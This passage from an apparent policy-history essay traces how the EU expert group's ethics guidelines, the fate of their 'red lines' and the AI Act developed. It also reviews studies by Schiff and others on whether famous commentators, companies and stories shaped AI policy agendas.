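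Three weeks after the paper appeared, the expert group (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The group built its first chapter around the paper's five principles and credited AI4People with having "proposed and justified" them. In a footnote, it explained that the literature normally used "explainability" and that it had taken the rarer word "explicability" from Floridi's paper. This is much stronger evidence of influence than any of the quotations from Hawking or Kissinger in official documents.

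Floridi was himself a member of the group, however, as were his co-authors Virginia Dignum, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi, so some of the same people had written both lists. The University of Oxford's case study *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age* presents the guidelines as a result of his research. It cites a letter from Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, praising the research's "major impact" on government, business and universities. British universities write such case studies for an assessment that helps decide their funding, and they ask for the supporting letters, but the citations in the guidelines do not depend on anyone's testimony.

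In the final guidelines of 8 April 2019, the group cut the list to four. It kept autonomy and explicability, renamed non-maleficence "prevention of harm", replaced justice with "fairness" and dropped beneficence. Smuha lists beneficence among the most controversial points, and adds that members often did not divide by the kind of organisation they came from. That is understandable, because a duty to do good can oblige a company to show that its product benefits society, but it can also give the company an argument for selling more AI. Floridi and his colleagues had warned that people might underuse AI out of fear. Some of beneficence remained later in the document, where "societal and environmental wellbeing" became one of seven more practical requirements.

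Hawking and Musk had endorsed the Asilomar principles, so part of what they supported reached Brussels by this route, though in a much weaker form. The Asilomar text mentions machines that improve themselves and calls for caution about the limits of future AI. AI4People treated these, along with privacy, as examples of the duty to do no harm. The expert group's draft discussed discrimination, manipulation and vulnerable people under that duty. The group left self-improving machines to a separate passage, which proved even more controversial than beneficence.

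### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed four: autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and systems that hide that they are machines. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed. Pachl also blamed them, and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment.

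The December 2018 draft already used the softer term "critical concerns" and noted that members had not agreed how serious the concerns were. The April text kept the subjects but removed the word "non-negotiable" and every mention of "red lines". *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) supports Metzinger's account of the result. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on some passages near the end of the process, but none of them survived.

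A section on long-term risks was also removed, but industry does not seem to have been mainly responsible. In the draft, the group had written that artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI then seemed very unlikely but could do great harm. The group explained in a footnote that a system which kept redesigning itself might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them". This was close to Bostrom's argument, closer than anything in the main recommendations of the Commons committee or the White House. Another footnote raised the possibility of conscious machines suffering, a subject Metzinger had written about for years.

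Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi, both ethics specialists, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay that fear of superintelligence distracted people from real problems. On the other side, the group included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of CSER, the Cambridge institute that Hawking advised. Smuha recalls that members were still arguing about general AI in the last hour of their last meeting. They settled on a footnote recording that some of them took such risks seriously and many others found them unrealistic.

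Metzinger lost two arguments for different reasons. Companies had a commercial interest in avoiding prohibitions, while the opponents of the long-term section included philosophers who thought it was mistaken. Smuha presents the group's need for consensus as a protection, since no faction could impose its views on the rest, but it also allowed a determined minority to remove almost anything.

### The charge of ethics washing

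In his slides of March 2019, Metzinger defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The term was already in use, but he made it famous with *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article published the day after the Commission presented the guidelines. In it, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject.

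The longer extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* include his attack on the guidelines' main idea, "trustworthy AI". He called it conceptual nonsense because only people can deserve or betray trust. He argued that an untrustworthy government with reliable software will behave badly more efficiently. He suspected that the phrase served to develop markets and that the ethical debate was decoration for an investment strategy.

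The draft partly supports him. The group described ethics as a way "to develop a unique brand of AI" and wrote that Europe could spread its approach only if it was competitive. *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe*, a German study, also describes trustworthy AI as Europe's intended selling point against American and Chinese competitors, and its subtitle is a question about whether the idea is a mark of distinction or a sales trick. The House of Lords had similarly combined ethics with national advantage a year earlier.

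Smuha answered most of the charges. The group wrote non-binding guidelines because the Commission had asked for them, and expert groups cannot make law anyway. The members stated twice that they did not mean to replace or discourage regulation. They also clarified that trust referred to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the software. On trade-offs, they wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should go ahead with a system in a form that allows no ethically acceptable compromise. Metzinger was therefore not quite right that everything in the document had become negotiable, although the group did not list forbidden uses.

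Every member signed the guidelines, including Metzinger, and nobody used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. In June 2019 the same 52 people published their policy recommendations, which called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the other critical concerns. Given these recommendations, it is more plausible that companies used the group to delay legislation than to prevent it. Klöver and Fanta found that the group had interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, which suited those companies.

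### From the white paper to the AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised in July 2019 to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first hundred days. On 19 February 2020 she instead published a white paper. It kept the goal of trustworthy AI and the group's seven requirements, and proposed that companies prove the safety of high-risk systems before selling them, but it contained no red lines. In a leaked draft, officials had considered banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, but in the final version they only called for a debate.

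Metzinger and another philosopher in the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, reviewed the white paper two months later in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They praised the advance checks and the mention of risks to mental health, which they connected with the business model of companies such as Facebook. They objected to the omission of autonomous weapons and to rules that applied only in certain sectors, because software spreads easily from one use to another. The Commission had not waited for the group's final results or even sent its members a copy of the white paper. The two philosophers concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

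That judgement was too early. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, with a list of prohibited practices near the beginning, and the Act became law in 2024. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats the seven requirements. The concerns from the 2018 draft ended up as follows:

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
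| Identification without consent | Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes, threats and missing people; nobody may build face databases by indiscriminate scraping |
| Covert AI | Providers must design systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military uses |
| Self-improving or conscious AI | No ban, but makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks |

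The Act also prohibits harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age or disability, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, recognising emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars who study present harms with informing the Act, and contrast its approach with speculation about the future. Their account is true of the original proposal, but the duties on general-purpose models came later, mostly after the release of ChatGPT. The preamble to the final Act also mentions problems in keeping such models aligned with human intentions. After the technology changed, this worry, which the expert group had reduced to a footnote, returned to European policy, as it did in Britain.

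The group's contribution to the bans is harder to judge. Metzinger's list preceded the law by several years and matches it quite closely. But MEPs and civil-rights groups also campaigned against mass surveillance while the Commission was drafting, and Chinese social scoring was a familiar example of what Europeans did not want. MEPs had been asking for legislation since the robotics resolution of 2017. Europe would very probably have regulated AI without the philosophers, but they gave officials a vocabulary and an early list of the worst cases, which the campaign against those practices could build on.

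The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It cited the late arrival of technical standards and the cost to European companies, so competitiveness, which had helped to sell the ethics framing, was now a reason to delay part of the law.

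### Harari and Zuboff

Yuval Noah Harari had no seat on the group and held no office, but he was much better known than Floridi and Metzinger, who were members. He was a historian of medieval warfare at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and *Sapiens* had made him one of the world's bestselling authors. In October 2018 *The Atlantic* published his essay "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", adapted from his new book.

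Harari argued that liberal democracy had won the twentieth century partly because of the technology of the time. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, whereas the Soviet Union tried to process everything in one place and did it badly. He thought AI might reverse this advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put the records of a billion people into one database would have better algorithms than one that respected privacy. His example was genetics, where a dictatorship could order all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical histories.

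Harari also warned that workers replaced by machines would lose their economic importance and with it their political power, and that irrelevance is harder to fight than exploitation. He feared, too, that people might let algorithms choose what they studied, where they worked and even whom they married, until they lost the habit of deciding for themselves. Kissinger had expressed a similar fear four months earlier. Harari's main remedy was to regulate the ownership of data, though he admitted that people had little experience of doing so, because data, unlike land, is easy to copy and can be everywhere at once.

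Harari's claim about databases is the weakest part of his argument. Jeffrey Ding's objection to Kai-Fu Lee, that data is useless without good researchers and chips, applies here too. Developers trained ChatGPT and its early rivals largely on text from the public internet, so they did not need a government to seize medical records. Harari's argument is stronger on surveillance, where a state gains power by knowing a great deal about particular people.

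Few authors have had better access to politicians than Harari. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, on the same day as Macron and Angela Merkel, and returned in 2020 to warn that governments and companies would soon be able to "hack" human beings. He met Macron and Merkel, and held public conversations with the Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz and the Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte.

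Yet Harari's name does not appear in the 2019 guidelines, the 2020 white paper or the AI Act. Laws rarely cite essays, so his absence from the Act means little. His absence from the guidelines means more, because the group added academic footnotes and cited both Floridi and Metzinger. The guidelines do cover Harari's themes, including manipulation and the loss of autonomy, but many other writers had raised them, and Macron had spoken of a threat to democracy six months before the essay. Harari may have changed how individual leaders thought in ways that no document records. On the available evidence, though, a philosopher who could vote on the guidelines' wording had far more influence than Harari did through his fame and his meeting with Macron.

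Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published in English in January 2019, that internet companies collect more information about people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to advertisers. In her view, companies have a growing incentive to steer behaviour as well as observe it, because steering it makes their predictions more reliable. Critics said that she overstated how well targeted advertising works, and that much of what she described was ordinary capitalism.

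Zuboff's involvement is better documented in official records than Harari's, because in May 2019 she gave evidence in Ottawa to an international committee of legislators investigating data, privacy and democracy. In Europe her book came late. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018, and the expert group had published its warning about "manipulative" personalisation a month before the book appeared in English. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh accused Facebook of making its users more predictable and selling their attention, which is much like her argument, but they were criticising the Commission and did not mention her. She probably strengthened support for rules that were already on the way.

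### The Rome Call

On 28 February 2020, nine days after the white paper, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life presented the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The first signatories were the academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Floridi also had a part in this text. In a letter quoted by the University of Oxford, the academy's president credited his "influential contribution".

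The Catholic Church offered moral authority and a ceremony that company presidents would travel to attend, though it neither had nor claimed special knowledge of AI. The academy used both to collect signatures from a group that few politicians could have brought together. Jewish and Muslim leaders added theirs in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions did so in Hiroshima in 2024.

The Rome Call committed its signatories to little, because it had no inspectors, deadlines or penalties. Microsoft and IBM had already published similar principles. The Rome Call came too late to affect the white paper, and Italy was the only national government among the first signatories. Metzinger's charge of ethics washing fits the Rome Call better than the European guidelines, because the companies gained the Vatican's approval without accepting any new legal duty.

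## What document counts and experiments show

Several researchers have counted the ideas in large collections of documents and tweets, whether or not a celebrity appeared in them. This avoids the bias of starting with a famous essay and looking for its effects on government, a search that will usually find some. Two political scientists also ran an experiment in which they sent thousands of American legislators randomly assigned messages about AI and recorded who responded.

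The studies' results seem to conflict, largely because they measured different outcomes. Some measured attention, meaning how much people talk about AI or whether they open a message about it. Others measured the terms officials use to describe the problem. Few could measure what a government then funds, requires or forbids. These outcomes can differ even for one legislator, who can click on a story about a wrongful arrest, talk about fairness in a speech the following week, and vote only for a training programme.

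### Were AI experts absent?

Galanos made the strongest claim for the commentators' influence. In his 2019 article, he traced the impact of their warnings on policy documents and noted an "overall absence of experts" in the debates. He used "experts" to mean people with knowledge of AI itself, and recommended that governments involve more of them. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he again credits Hawking and Musk with influencing policy discourse in those years despite having little or no experience of programming AI.

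The British record does not fit this well. At the Commons committee's hearing in May 2016, the chair put her first question to Jennings, a professor of artificial intelligence. Osborne, who worked on machine learning, gave evidence a month later. In Washington, Felten's subcommittee heard from AI researchers at public workshops and quoted one of their technical papers at length. Governments seem to have had little trouble finding computer scientists to consult.

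Galanos is more convincing about who chose the subject. In his 2023 thesis, he describes AI researchers entering the public debate mainly to reply to famous outsiders. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, dismissed Musk's call for regulation in 2017 because nobody could foresee the danger it was supposed to prevent. After Kissinger's essay came out, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked him on Twitter, "do you want to hear my thoughts about the Vietnam War?" LeCun suspected that powerful people worried about robots taking over because taking over was their own job. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Galanos quotes, thought that AI researchers often seemed to be trying to win a game against their critics, who kept moving the goalposts. The Commons hearing was somewhat similar, in that the AI professor spoke first but was answering a question about Musk's "demon" remark.

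AI researchers also disagreed about the danger Bostrom described. In 2016 Etzioni surveyed some of them and argued that the results refuted Bostrom. Russell objected in a co-written MIT Technology Review article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had ignored Bostrom's explanation of the danger, and that this explanation was why the book had made such an impact. An official who wanted expert advice on superintelligence could therefore have found a respected AI researcher on either side.

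A chronology can show that a committee had heard of Hawking, but not how many others ignored him. Galanos's own thesis suggests that the warnings did not determine how governments understood AI. He concluded that governments had come to treat it as a very narrow technical field, with little or no connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence.

### Fear without a disaster

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), Neri and Cozman used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with danger. They relied on the social amplification of risk, a theory that public fear depends on how people and institutions pass on news of a danger, as well as on the harm it does. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, killed nobody at the time but turned many Americans against nuclear power.

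Neri and Cozman found that people who connected AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Musk talked about summoning the demon that October, and Hawking gave his BBC interview in December. Neri and Cozman concluded that public statements by experts, rather than actual disasters, had done most to change how people saw the risk. They count as experts some of the people whose knowledge of AI Galanos questions, but they agree with him about how much such statements mattered.

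This is probably the best evidence that elite commentary had a large-scale effect. The dates fit closely, and no AI catastrophe occurred that autumn that could explain the change. Musk's effect is harder to separate from Bostrom's, since Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* to his followers that August. The outcome is also limited to attention among Twitter users, who are not typical of the public, let alone of civil servants.

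Existential risk also dominated only the discussion of AI's risks, not the discussion of AI as a whole. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million tweets from 2017 to 2019 with the hashtag #AI. About 19 per cent used words associated with innovation, and only 5 per cent used words associated with ethics or social harm. Many people who use that hashtag probably work in technology or sell it, so the figures may understate public worry. They still suggest that someone following AI on Twitter in those years would have read far more about new products than about existential risk.

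Some critics of the warnings, including Floridi, thought they distracted people from real problems. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) publicises research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which found that stories about existential risk did not draw people's concern away from AI's immediate harms. This may not hold for officials, because a committee has to divide limited hearing time between subjects.

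### Sixty-three federal documents

Schiff's study of American federal documents comes closest to a systematic test of whether the commentators' ideas reached official texts. He took 66 strategic documents from the government website AI.gov and dropped one duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI. The remaining 63 included strategies, technical reports, budgets, requests for information and international agreements. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and framings they contained.

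Schiff asked whether American AI policy was still "traditional", with experts and companies in charge and economic growth as the goal, or had become "transformative", with social goals and a larger role for the public. He sorted the focusing events in the documents the same way. He classed scandals, disasters and protests as transformative, and technical advances, victories in games, military developments, adoption by industry and the concerns of experts as traditional.

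Almost 96 per cent of the focusing events were traditional, as were 84 per cent of the indicators, the statistics that officials use as signs of a problem. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Newspapers were reporting on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and crashes involving self-driving cars, but federal documents mentioned very little of this.

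Schiff also looked for the warnings of Hawking and Musk, and found them "hardly present". This is better evidence about the commentators than the 96 per cent figure, because he classified expert concerns as traditional, so a document that quoted Hawking on human extinction would have raised the percentage. His notes support the finding. He left artificial general intelligence out of his list of policy problems because the documents mentioned it fewer than 63 times in total, less than once each on average. The sixteen problems he kept were mentioned 4,689 times in total.

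AlphaGo's victory plays a small part in the documents. Schiff's example of a typical passage comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which cites chess and Go as tasks at which AI had overtaken people. The officials used the games as proof that the technology was advancing, without drawing Kissinger's conclusion about human reason or Hawking's about human survival.

The method has some gaps that matter for tracing influence. Schiff generally excluded footnotes and appendices, where an official is most likely to cite a book. He also coded everything himself, so nobody can check how often a second reader would have agreed, although he recoded a sample to improve consistency. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch. Hearings, private meetings and lobbying are missing, so the count would miss Musk's conversation with Obama and much of what Schmidt told officials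 in person. The small number of references shows that agencies seldom used the famous warnings to justify their policies, but some officials may still have taken them seriously.

### Did competition win?

Schiff found that the innovation framing, which presents AI as a source of growth and productivity, appeared in 59 of the 63 documents, the ethics framing in 57 and the geopolitical framing in only 37. Readers of Cruz's opening statement, Schmidt's speech and the *National Security Strategy* might have expected rivalry with China to be more prominent.

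Long documents can mention everything, however, so Schiff also asked which framing each one used most. Innovation led in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4, and the other seven had no clear leader. The effect of length is visible when these results are set beside those of his Twitter study:

| Texts | Number | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets, 2017–2019 | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
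| Tweets by members of Congress, 2017–2019 | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles, 2017–2019 | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |
| Federal documents, 2016–2020 | 63 | 94% | 90% | 59% |

Each percentage is the share of texts that use a framing at least once. Schiff searched the tweets and articles for keywords but read and labelled the federal documents, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Competition comes last or nearly last in every row, and its share is smallest in the shortest texts, where the writer has to choose among framings.

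This weakens the claim that competition framing prevailed but does not refute it, because Schiff's geopolitical category is narrower than competition framing as a whole. In 2019 the White House's science council wrote that research spending would protect "American innovation and international leadership", appealing to both growth and rivalry. Some of what Schiff counted as innovation must have been about keeping ahead of other countries.

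The documents also combined the framings more than they set them against each other. Thirty-six of the 37 documents that used the geopolitical framing also used the other two. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, thought they might need to follow rivals' military AI partly because those rivals might have fewer ethical qualms about building it. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, hoped to make trustworthy AI an advantage in the global market, and the European Commission planned to do the same.

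A count of paragraphs measures how much officials wrote about a topic, but it may not show why they wrote. Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI is short, but it instructed agencies across the government, and Schiff notes that many of the documents were direct responses to executive orders and the American AI Initiative. Fear of China could have prompted an agency to write a report that was almost entirely about datasets and training. The counts do rule out the stronger claim that officials thought about AI mainly as a contest. The problem they raised most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits, which a government could worry about even if it had no rivals.

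### Ethics in the introduction

Anyone who had campaigned for AI ethics would welcome the figure of 57 documents. Schiff called the attention to ethics striking and thought it might be unprecedented in technology policy. He then examined where ethics appeared in the documents and what purpose it served.

Ethics was prominent in the documents' introductions and mission statements but appeared less in the detailed sections. Officials often valued it as a means to other goals. The Department of Homeland Security wanted the public's trust partly to protect its own reputation. The Commerce Department worried that people who suspected a system of bias might be slow to adopt it. Schiff classified privacy, transparency and safety as "hybrid" problems because addressing them could also help sell more AI. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values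 together made up only about 16 per cent of the problems mentioned.

The recommendations were even more conventional. Just over half fell into four groups: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and education for a skilled workforce. Only 24 documents proposed consulting the public. So few suggested changes to the social safety net that Schiff dropped the category. Obama's advisers had called for stronger unemployment insurance in December 2016, but it seems hardly anyone in the federal government took this up over the next four years.

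Schiff argues that officials adopt ethical proposals when a technical remedy seems available and existing values permit it. In 2019 the government's standards institute reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but said it was "not clear how that should be done". Agencies also interpreted ethics in terms of their own work. The highway safety agency could address the safety of self-driving cars but had no means of reducing inequality across society. The armed forces and intelligence agencies were unusually active on ethics, perhaps because they already had rules on the use of force and could extend them to new weapons.

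Comparative research suggests that the emphasis on growth was common outside the United States, so the American results may not reflect American politics alone. In Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison, the French, German, American and Chinese governments all described AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they had listened to different people. Villani advised France and Schmidt advised the United States, so neither man's influence can explain why all four governments described AI this way. International rankings of AI, which Schiff discusses, may have encouraged it. These rankings are mostly based on data, research output and skilled people, so a minister who wants a higher ranking has good reason to focus a strategy on them.

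### An experiment by email

Documents and tweets can show that two things happened together, but an experiment can better show whether one caused the other. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy and invite them to a webinar that December.

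Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned the offices to six versions of the email. One pair of versions told a story, another gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control pair described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each pair, one version emphasised technological competition and the other emphasised ethics. The stories included one about growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match.

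The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. (In a shorter account for the London School of Economics, they put the effect of stories at 30 per cent.) The difference between stories and information was too small to mean much. The researchers were surprised that stories did as well as information, because governments had spent years creating task forces and fellowships to obtain technical expertise.

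These are relative increases. If ten in every hundred offices responded to the control email, a rise of 34 per cent would mean that between thirteen and fourteen responded to a story. Clicking a link is also a small commitment, and in many offices the person who clicked may have been an assistant. The experiment measured attention and did not track whether the legislators later proposed or supported a bill.

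Legislators responded equally well to the ethics and competition versions, whatever their party. This suggests that a lack of interest among politicians was not why ethics lost ground in official documents. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. Outsiders probably have the best chance of persuading politicians before they have formed their opinions, which for national governments was from 2014 to 2018.

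The experiment supports the view that vivid stories can attract legislators to a technical subject, which helps explain why Blackwood quoted Musk's remark about a demon and not Bostrom's reasoning about goals. However, all the emails came from the same organisation, and the experiment did not compare a warning from a celebrated physicist with the same warning from an unknown one, so it cannot be used to estimate how much Musk's name added.

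Similar evidence comes from outside AI. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. In the first two, legislators were significantly more likely to open a fact sheet when the sender told a story about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. Kissinger began his essay with such a story, about how he nearly walked out of a session on AI.

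### Who leads Congress?

Schiff's study of Twitter tested whether public discussion influences what members of Congress talk about. He compared 4.9 million public tweets with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, week by week from January 2017 to December 2019. An earlier study of a hundred policy topics had found that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities, so he had reason to expect little influence.

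If interest in AI is growing everywhere, tweets about it from Congress and the public will rise together even if neither group influences the other. Schiff therefore used a statistical model that allows for the trend in each series, and tested whether Congress tweeted more in weeks when the public tweeted unusually often. A rise of one standard deviation in public tweets, roughly the size of an ordinary fluctuation, went with about 1.5 extra tweets from Congress that week, or 22 per cent above its usual level. A similar rise in congressional tweets went with only 2 per cent more public tweets.

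That contrast is weaker evidence of who led whom than it appears. Congress usually sent fewer than seven tweets about AI a week, while the public total was above 31,000, so one or two more tweets from Congress were a large percentage increase. Both associations were about equally unlikely to be due to chance. Better evidence comes from another model, in which Schiff used the previous two weeks of tweets and articles to predict the next ones. Public tweets accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and congressional tweets had no comparable effect on the public.

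The association was clear only for AI in general and for the innovation framing, where it was 20 per cent. For ethics it was 13 per cent, which could easily have been chance, and for competition it was under 4 per cent. The ethics result is uncertain because members of Congress together usually sent only about two such tweets a week, too few to detect a modest effect. It does not contradict the email experiment, since a legislator may well read an email about a wrongful arrest but ignore a hashtag.

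Congress's wording on AI changed rapidly in these three years. The share of its AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half, overtaking innovation, and the share about competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Since neither the public nor the *New York Times* seems to have led the shift toward competition, Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and geopolitical specialists. Schmidt's speeches and the work of CNAS fit that explanation, but Schiff did not include such specialists in his data. He also had no separate category for existential risk, and he warns that outside events could have influenced the public and Congress at the same time.

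The laws Congress passed did not follow what its members tweeted about. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies assess their automated systems for bias, came before Congress in 2019 and did not pass. Congress had created a commission on AI and national security through the 2018 defence law, when competition was still a small part of members' tweets. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and adding a provision to it takes much less public enthusiasm than passing new rules for companies.

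### From a story to a statute

American states passed a few AI laws early enough for researchers to trace a framing through to a vote. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied four such laws from 2019 to 2022 and surveyed state legislators at the end of that period. The survey reached 129 responses, about 2 per cent of the offices contacted, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Legislators who responded are also likely to be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

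Among those who answered, 73 per cent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But two-thirds of Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or leaving it to industry.

Idaho's 2019 law shows how much can depend on wording. Some courts use software to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, and the original bill required proof that such tools were free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed. A lawyer for the state's defence attorneys thought cash bail was the greater injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", which is close to Kingdon's description of how policymaking often works. The sponsor then began talking about transparency instead of racial bias. He removed the requirement to prove fairness,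 kept public access to the tools' documentation, and won a unanimous vote.

One of the bill's strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, whose members would lose business if software replaced cash bail. Its director told legislators that transparency was the heart of the bill whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. The ethics framing and a commercial interest had both helped to produce the law, which no longer required the fairness that its supporters had first demanded.

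In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative, objected to relying on notification alone because it might give employers cover to use the software.

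In 2021, Colorado's legislators split along party lines over a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill, the insurance industry testified against it, and no academics testified. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, which attracted Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues think academics helped because both parties trusted them on specific questions, though the two bills also differed in subject and in who stood to lose money.

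Politicians had found it easy to agree about AI while discussing it in general terms, but the researchers expected such agreement to become rarer. By 2025 they saw AI becoming attached to issues that already divided the parties, such as racial justice, while lobbyists organised and legislators moved from notices and disclosure to stricter rules.

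## Other explanations for the same agendas

Bail companies, insurers and civil rights groups fought over the first American state laws on AI, and no famous physicist or former statesman played a visible part. National governments might also have reached their agendas without famous commentators. Companies were lobbying them, other countries were publishing strategies they could copy, specialists and campaigners were documenting harm, and ministries already had budgets and routines that could accommodate a new technology. The dates are unusually clear for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so that case can be used to test how much the famous commentators added.

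### Companies

Companies had access to officials that few essayists had. Google spent about $18 million on lobbying in Washington in 2017, more than any other company, although this also covered tax, privacy and other issues. Industry representatives also held many of the seats on the European Commission's expert group and on Congress's AI commission.

Companies also supplied much of the news. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 per cent of the articles concerned new industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics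 and six times the share that relied on people in government. Journalists often presented AI as a good solution to a public problem and rarely asked whether something else would work better. A minister who followed this coverage would have thought of AI mainly as something the country ought to adopt, which is also how most of Schiff's federal documents presented it.

Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles, a very large share for one person, but the figure does not distinguish coverage of his warnings from coverage of his cars. It is also hard to treat industry influence and elite commentary as competing explanations, because Musk, Schmidt and Lee all had money in the technology they were discussing.

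*Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) compared the subjects that the German government stressed in its AI strategy of November 2018 with those raised in parliament, in two newspapers and in the government's consultation of companies, associations and other interested groups. The strategy's correlation with the consultation was 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.77 for the newspapers and 0.51 for parliament. Organised interests therefore seem to have been closer to the government's thinking than elected members were. But the consultation's respondents were commenting on parts of the strategy, so they may have followed the government's priorities rather than set them.

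Companies succeeded most clearly in getting things removed, such as the "red lines" in the European guidelines. They had less reason to present AI to governments as a danger, and their lobbying cannot explain why MPs asked about Skynet.

### Copying other governments

Once a few governments had AI strategies, the rest could model theirs on them. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 English-language national strategies from 2017 to 2025. Support for national research appears in 71 of them and the ethical use of AI in 68. Becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59, though most of these countries cannot achieve it. Human rights are a goal in only 23 and national security in only 15, though some governments may have dealt with security in separate documents. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy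 by the end of 2020. The Stanford AI Index's figure is lower, at more than 30, probably because the two define a strategy differently.

Similar texts do not prove copying. Faveri and Bhasin themselves warn that governments may respond independently to the same events. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a paper on the public lists some governments keep of their own AI systems, adds that administrators face similar problems and have a limited vocabulary for describing AI.

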